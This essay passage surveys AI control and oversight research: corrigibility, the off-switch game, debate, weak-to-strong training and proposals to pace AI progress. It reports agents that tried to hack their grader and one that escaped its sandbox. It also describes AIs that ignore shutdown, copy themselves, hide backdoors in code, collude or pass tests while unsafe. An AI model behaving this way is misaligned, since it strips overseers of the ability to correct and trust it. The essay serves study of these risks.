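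Loops can also break the guarantee that a system will halt. An AI agent typically runs a language model repeatedly until a task is complete, which may never happen. Developers can restore the guarantee by capping the number of steps. Melo and colleagues stress that a system that always halts may still be misaligned, but halting makes it possible, in principle, to find out.

### When the system rewrites itself

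A certificate that today's version of an AI is safe may not apply to tomorrow's version. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, accepts that people can check one fixed, finite system, although the check may take impossibly long. Chess, for example, is finite, but nobody can search all of its roughly 10^44 positions. He then considers self-modifying systems in which the rule that turns each version of a program into the next can make at least some safe programs unsafe. He proves that, under certain technical conditions, no algorithm can tell for every program whether the next change will preserve its safety status. The proof applies the same theorem as before, but to staying safe instead of being safe.

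Testing each new version doesn't remove the problem. Gumbau Mezquita describes a system that answers test questions 0 to t correctly and misbehaves on question t + 1. Each time the testers add a question, the next version learns to answer it but misbehaves on the one after it, so every version gets a perfect score while still being unsafe.

Such a system is unlikely to arise by accident. Pérez-Acle ran simulations on 2.2 million random programs and found that the obstacles to certifying safety come from adversarial programs rather than typical ones. This is reassuring about ordinary software, but not about an AI that tried to get a dangerous update past its inspectors, because that AI would be an adversary.

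Developers can get around the theorem by permitting only a small set of changes that they know to be safe, or by stopping the system after every change and checking it again before it resumes. The system then improves more slowly, improves less, or both. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) similarly concludes that no universal method can certify every proposed self-improvement, and that certification is possible only if the evaluation and the number of proposals are limited. Gumbau Mezquita's theorem shows that nobody can certify once and for all that self-modifying systems will stay safe while they are free to change in any way, but he says it doesn't show that they are actually unsafe.

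### Must a controller match what it controls?

Yampolskiy also draws on cybernetics, the study of control and feedback. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), the psychiatrist Ross Ashby set out the law of requisite variety, which *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) quotes as "only variety in R can force down the variety due to D". R is a regulator, D is the source of the disturbances R must counteract, and variety is the number of distinct states each can take. If there are 12 possible disturbances and the regulator has 3 possible responses, it can't reduce the number of outcomes below 12/3 = 4. *The CASE Framework* (2026) concludes that unaided human oversight of AI agents must fail, because the range of things the agents can do keeps growing and human capacity doesn't.

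In 1970, Ashby and Roger Conant published the good regulator theorem, often summarized as the claim that every good regulator must be a model of the system it regulates. Yampolskiy argues that people can't model a superintelligence and therefore can't control one.

A household thermostat shows the flaw in this reasoning. It can only turn the heating on or off, but it keeps the temperature steady despite frost, open windows and a room full of guests. It does this without a model of windows or guests, because it only has to measure the temperature it controls.

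Ashby's arithmetic assumes that, for any given response, different disturbances lead to different outcomes. The limit doesn't apply to the thermostat because one response, turning on the heat, corrects for many causes of cold. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) therefore states the law more narrowly: a regulator has to match only the variety it must compensate for.

The good regulator theorem is also narrower than its summary. *Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* (2026) states that the simplest of the best possible regulators must be a "homomorphic image" of the system, a simplified picture that can treat many different states as one. The thermostat's picture has just two states, too cold and warm enough. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) describes a more rigorous result from engineering, the internal model principle. Under certain conditions, a controller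 that cancels a disturbance perfectly must contain a copy of whatever generates the disturbance, though it doesn't need a copy of the whole system.

An off switch works like the thermostat. An AI may be planning any of a million things, but it can't do any of them without electricity, so its overseers don't need a separate response to each plan. They do need to know when to use the switch, and the switch has to work.

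Both conditions could fail. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* gives the example of a heating system that is too weak for a blizzard, and distinguishes what a system can do from what it will do. An off switch provides no control if nobody dares to use it because hospitals depend on the AI. Unlike cold weather, a superintelligence might also resist control by copying itself to another computer or talking its operators out of switching it off.

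A thermostat also reacts only once the room has started to cool. Ashby showed that a regulator that gets information about disturbances only from its own errors can never be perfect, because the better it works, the less information it gets. An error of half a degree does no harm in a living room, but with a superintelligence, the first visible error might be one that people can't correct.

### How much certainty is enough?

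In a podcast interview that *Why They Disagree* (2025) analyzes, Yampolskiy compared achieving the permanent safety he demands to building a perpetual motion machine. He argued that guaranteeing safety would require developers to write the most complex software ever made without a single bug and keep it bug-free for a hundred years or more.

Even a small yearly risk of disaster can become a near certainty over a long enough time, but not if it shrinks fast enough. Suppose the chance of disaster is 0.1% a year. If it stays there, the chance of at least one disaster in n years is 1 − 0.999^n, or about 63% over 1,000 years. If the yearly chance instead halves every decade, the first decade adds about 1%, the next 0.5%, then 0.25% and so on, and the total never goes above about 2%.

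| Period | Yearly risk stays at 0.1% | Yearly risk starts at 0.1% and halves every decade |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 100 years | 9.5% | 2.0% |
| 1,000 years | 63% | 2.0% |

Imperfect software could therefore stay safe permanently, but only if the yearly risk starts low and keeps falling. If the yearly risk started at 5% and halved every decade, the total risk would be about 64%, about the same as a constant yearly risk of 0.1% for a thousand years. The risk also isn't guaranteed to fall. Developers might learn from experience, but each new version of the AI could also be more capable and harder to check.

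*Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) examines a safety gate that accepts or rejects each change a self-improving AI proposes. The total risk stays limited if the chance of wrongly accepting a dangerous change falls quickly enough, for example in proportion to 1/n² at the nth change. The paper proves that a gate relying on statistical classification can achieve this only by also rejecting nearly all useful changes. A gate that verifies each change can keep accepting useful ones, but people would have to be able to verify them.

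Yampolskiy himself writes that if people gave up some capability in return for some control, the resulting system could "still be very beneficial and present only a limited degree of risk". He also says that people can make AI safer in proportion to their efforts. This is hard to reconcile with his statement that there is no such thing as partial safety. If effort reduces the risk, then risk comes in degrees, and people have to decide how much to accept.

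His demand for caution is still justified despite this objection. If the disaster in the table is human extinction, a 2% chance of it means an expected 160 million deaths among the eight billion people now alive, not counting future generations. Developers would have to get the starting risk far below 0.1% a year before most people could reasonably call the system safe, though they would never have to prove that the risk was zero.

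## Can a weaker overseer check and correct a stronger AI?

People who can't prove that an AI is safe can still try to catch its mistakes and correct them. This works only if they can recognize a mistake and the AI accepts the correction.

### The off-switch game

Russell wants AI to accept correction because it isn't sure what people want. An AI that is certain of its objective, like his coffee robot, has no reason to let someone switch it off, because it would then fail to achieve that objective. An uncertain AI does have a reason, because a person who reaches for the switch may know that the AI is about to do something terrible. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and two colleagues worked this out mathematically in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016).

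In the game, an AI is considering an action that could help or harm people. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for a human to allow it or switch the AI off. Suppose the action has a 60% chance of being worth +10 to people and a 40% chance of being worth −20. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. A human who always knows which case it is would allow the action only when it helps, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 on average.

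Now suppose the AI is 95% sure that the action is worth +10 and not −20, and the human decides wrongly one time in five. Acting is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 20 = 8.5. Waiting is worth 0.95 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.05 × 0.2 × 20 = 7.4, mostly because the human blocks a fifth of the good actions.

| AI's confidence that the action is good | Human's error rate | Acting at once | Waiting for the human |
|---|---|---|---|
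| 60% | 0 | −2 | 6 |
| 60% | 1 in 5 | −2 | 3.2 |
| 95% | 1 in 5 | 8.5 | 7.4 |

With these payoffs and a human who errs one time in five, the AI does better by ignoring the human once it is more than about 89% sure. An AI that knows more than its overseer therefore has less reason to defer. If its confidence is justified, people also benefit when it ignores the human, getting 8.5 instead of 7.4. But people need an off switch most when the AI is confident and wrong. Ryan Carey showed in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018) that an AI of this kind may ignore a shutdown command if its designers wrongly described what people might want.

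Russell's remedy is to have the AI start by considering a very broad range of possible human preferences, so that it never rules out the true ones. Yudkowsky replies that a superintelligence would eventually learn all it could from watching people. Asking them again wouldn't reduce any remaining uncertainty, so the AI would have no further reason to let them overrule it.

### Goals that get in the way of correction

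Yudkowsky and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit he co-founded, think that corrigibility conflicts with pursuing goals at all. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Nate Soares, Yudkowsky and two co-authors tried to design an AI that would shut down when someone pressed a button. Suppose the AI expects 100 points if it keeps working. If its designers give it 50 points for shutting down when the button is pressed, it gains by keeping people away from the button. If they give it 150, it gains by getting people to press the button, perhaps by frightening them.

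If the designers made the two rewards exactly equal, the AI would have no reason to interfere with the button, but also no reason to repair a broken one or to put a button in any new AI it built. Soares and his co-authors found no design that met all their requirements. Yudkowsky expects obedience trained into a weak system to break down as the system gets smarter and better at getting around obstacles to its goals, including human correction.

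Christiano disagrees, arguing that a roughly corrigible AI would help its overseers find its remaining flaws because it would know that they wanted to fix them. Small errors would then shrink instead of growing. The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes training AIs to have no preference between running for a short or a long time, while still preferring better results within any given period. Such an AI wouldn't give anything up to delay its own shutdown. Thornley and his colleagues have trained agents this way in small grid worlds, but these agents are far simpler than a system that could plan ways to evade its overseers.

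Bengio would avoid the conflict by building a "Scientist AI" that has no goals. In a 2025 paper, he and his colleagues describe a system with two parts. One proposes theories that explain the available data, and the other uses them to answer questions, giving a probability for each answer. The system could help with research and guard an ordinary AI agent. Before the agent acted, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action would cause serious harm, and a simple program would block the action if that probability was too high.

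A system that only predicts, such as a Scientist AI, has no reason to resist shutdown. But its users could turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking which action would most probably make them rich and then carrying out the answers. If it were used to check a very capable agent, it would also need to foresee the effects of that agent's actions. A Scientist AI much weaker than the agent would find this as hard as a human overseer would.

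### Debate and weak teachers

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei, all then at OpenAI, proposed having two equally capable AIs argue for opposite answers in front of a weaker judge. Suppose the AIs disagree about whether a thousand-page budget balances. The judge can't check every page, but the AI that says it doesn't balance can point to one wrong sum for the judge to check. The method relies on lies being harder to defend than to expose.

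In an idealized debate between perfect debaters, a judge who can check only short arguments can settle far harder questions than the same judge could by checking a single adviser's proof. Real debaters are imperfect, so a dishonest one might give a long argument containing a mistake that neither side can find.

In OpenAI's 2023 paper *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Collin Burns and his colleagues had a model about as capable as GPT-2 label a set of tasks, then trained the much stronger GPT-4 on those labels, mistakes included. They measured how much of the gap GPT-4 closed between the weak model's score and the score GPT-4 would reach if trained on correct labels. If those scores were 60% and 90%, a score of 75% would close half the gap. GPT-4 typically closed about half the gap on language tasks, and nearly 80% when the training encouraged it to keep its own confident answers where they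 differed from the weak model's labels. When the task was to predict which chatbot answers people prefer, it closed only about a tenth.

A strong model can therefore learn more from a weak teacher than the teacher knows, probably because the lessons bring out abilities it already has. This doesn't show that it would adopt the teacher's aims. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites later work in which strong models behaved well on questions their supervisor understood but remained misaligned on others.

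Jin and colleagues gave the weak model the easier job of criticizing the strong model's answer, which the strong model then revised. On 60 competition mathematics problems, the weak model solved 24 alone and the strong model solved 43, or 45 after the weak model's criticism. On a test of following instructions, the strong model's score rose from 61.6% to 72.1%. But it rose to 68.3% even when the researchers deliberately chose the least helpful criticisms, so much of the gain may have come from trying again.

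### How oversight fares as the gap widens

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how quickly oversight fails as the capability gap grows. They used Elo ratings, which come from chess. If the stronger side is rated d points higher, the weaker side's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^(d/400)).

When two sides are 400 Elo points apart, the stronger one wins about ten contests in eleven. One study had language models of different strengths play four games in which an overseer tries to stop another AI from deceiving it or escaping. The study then fitted curves to the results and calculated how often oversight would succeed if the overseen AI were 400 points ahead in general ability.

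| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the true answer after two AIs have argued | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Work with other players to identify a hidden enemy | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a flaw that an AI has hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping from a fictional company | 9.4% |

Even the best of these figures is far too low for a system that could cause a catastrophe, and all of them fall as the gap between overseer and AI grows. Debate did best because smarter judges performed better, while smarter debaters were no better at misleading them. But the games are crude, since the hidden flaws were often obvious to humans and an AI that role-plays an escape might not be able to carry one out.

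These estimates already allow for a chain of overseers, in which a trusted AI checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. The chain succeeds only if every step does. Suppose skill at a game rises point for point with general ability and neither role has an advantage. One overseer facing a 400-point gap succeeds 9% of the time, but a chain of two 200-point steps succeeds only 24% × 24% = 6% of the time. If the rules instead give the overseer a 400-point head start, a single step succeeds 50% of the time and the chain 76% × 76% = 58%. A chain can therefore help when the task favors the overseer, but it can lower the odds of success when it doesn't.

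*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examined when debate helps a weaker AI judge a stronger one. The stronger AI answered a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, a second copy of that AI, acting as critic, agreed or disagreed, and the weaker AI judged whether the answer was right. The critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of the five pairings of models, mainly because the judge accepted fewer wrong answers. One of these judges, Gemini 3 Flash, could solve only 12.5% of the puzzles itself, while the model it was judging solved 62.5%.

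Debate made no difference in the other two pairings, where the critic was no better than the judge at recognizing wrong answers and the judge tended to summarize the criticism instead of checking it. A single criticism worked about as well as a longer exchange, so this kind of oversight would take little computation. But the critic could give its own assessment and had no incentive to help the other AI deceive the judge. Engels and colleagues warn that advanced debaters might collude.

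*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports 507 judgments by non-experts. Participants chose between a true and a false statement about a little-known scientific or technological development, then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Accuracy didn't improve when a single AI argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time. Combining several people's verdicts in a weighted vote after a debate raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

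Debate mostly failed to help weaker AI judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% in one setting, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, possibly by chance. The AI judges already knew much more than the people did, so they had less room to improve. The people did learn from the debates, but their accuracy of 57.6% was not much better than the 50% expected from guessing.

People also tend to trust an AI that is usually right. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave participants long answers from GPT-4 and had them research the claims online. The participants became more confident in the answers even when the answers were wrong. In a separate experiment, seeing arguments for both possible answers helped people when the AI was mistaken but gave no overall advantage. As AI makes fewer mistakes, overseers may find it harder to stay alert for the rest.

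### What happened outside the experiments

The judges in these studies only had to evaluate answers, and no AI tampered with the evaluation. An overseer's ability to recognize a good answer is little help if the AI can change the score. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) reports that in summer 2026, the agents that attacked Hugging Face also tried to hack into the "grader" that scored their work. It also reports similar but less severe incidents across the industry, including at Anthropic, which Amodei heads.

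People did manage to correct these systems. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an agent escaped from its sandbox. But the pause came after the escape, and a more capable AI might leave less time to respond. Amodei fears that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet.

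The Hugging Face attack hurt nobody and did little economic damage, but Amodei thinks that more capable agents that were equally misaligned could have caused catastrophic damage. As models become more capable, their limitations protect people less, so oversight has to improve too. Amodei wants every leading AI company to give outside evaluators, such as the research group METR, the kind of access employees have. The evaluators would report incidents, check whether the company follows its safety practices, and help assess the alignment of its models and training methods. Anthropic has committed to this. Outside evaluators could reveal problems a company overlooks or hides, but they would be at the same disadvantage as the company when judging an AI more capable than they are.

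### Limiting the gap

If oversight fails when the capability gap between people and AI becomes too wide, developers could try to keep the gap narrow. In *People must remain in control of the future* (November 30, 2026), OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and its president Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, but developers would have to show that their safeguards were good enough before passing each one. Altman and Brockman write that even if an AI were perfectly aligned, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*).

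Constantin notes that the proposal doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. The education technologist Stephen Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, more bluntly called the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

OpenAI suggests perplexity as the yardstick. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed it eight days earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), where he regards progress in predicting text as the key to understanding progress in AI. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text, and a lower number is better. If a model gives each correct next word a probability of one in four, its perplexity is 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely words.

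In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the idea of shared measures but raised three objections. One is that perplexity measures only how well a model predicts text, which it learns in the first stage of training. Perplexity therefore misses the effects of reinforcement learning, the later stage in which rewards teach the model to solve problems and write code. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicted text better than its o3 model but scored 137 on a measure of general capability, compared with 149 for o3, so a limit on perplexity would have stopped the less capable model first.

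Kaplan also thinks developers could easily make a model's perplexity look worse without making the model weaker. A limit would also push them toward more reinforcement learning, which he believes carries a greater risk of misalignment. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (Ivanov) estimates how much progress would escape such a limit. Among models that anyone can download, those with the same perplexity still improved about 52% as fast as the best models overall. If that holds for the leading companies, a cap on perplexity could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) concludes that a limit would be useful but other ways of slowing AI would be better.

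Amodei wants the gap to grow more slowly, so he proposes that companies wait before using a new model to build the next one, initially for 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tests this proposal in a model of AI progress. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days, because research continued with the previous AI, which was only slightly worse. Amodei had hoped that slowing down might gain a year or two.

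In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei rejects a complete pause because he thinks it is infeasible, would give up great benefits and could let authoritarian states build advanced AI first. Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), he calls for pausing AI research as soon as possible and seeking an agreement with China. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström wants companies to stop even if their competitors don't. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he compares Amodei's plan to slowing down slightly while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

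### Merging with AI, or not building it

Another way to narrow the gap is to make people more capable. Elon Musk, whose company Neuralink makes brain implants, has suggested that humans merge with AI to keep up with it. Yampolskiy objects that the human part would contribute nothing a superintelligence couldn't do better, and would become a bottleneck that the combined system would eventually remove. Some evidence for this comes from a review of 106 experiments, cited by Recchia and colleagues, which found that when an AI was better than people at a task, people working with it usually did worse than the AI alone. A brain implant might allow much closer cooperation than those experiments did, but the person would still have to contribute something useful.

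Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, argues in *Control Inversion* (2025) that superintelligence would take power from people instead of giving it to them, and that nobody should build it on the current path. He compares its overseers to a chief executive who lives much more slowly than the rest of the company. If the staff worked fifty times faster, nearly a year would pass for them during each of the executive's weeks. Even well-meaning staff would have to make almost every decision without asking the executive.

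ControlAI, a campaign group based in London, also wants governments to prohibit superintelligence. Its 2024 plan *A Narrow Path* calls for measures to prevent anyone from building it for 20 years. Governments would have to decide which systems are too close to superintelligence, detect secret projects and persuade rival countries to comply. That would be very hard, but they would be overseeing companies and computer chips rather than trying to outwit a superintelligence.
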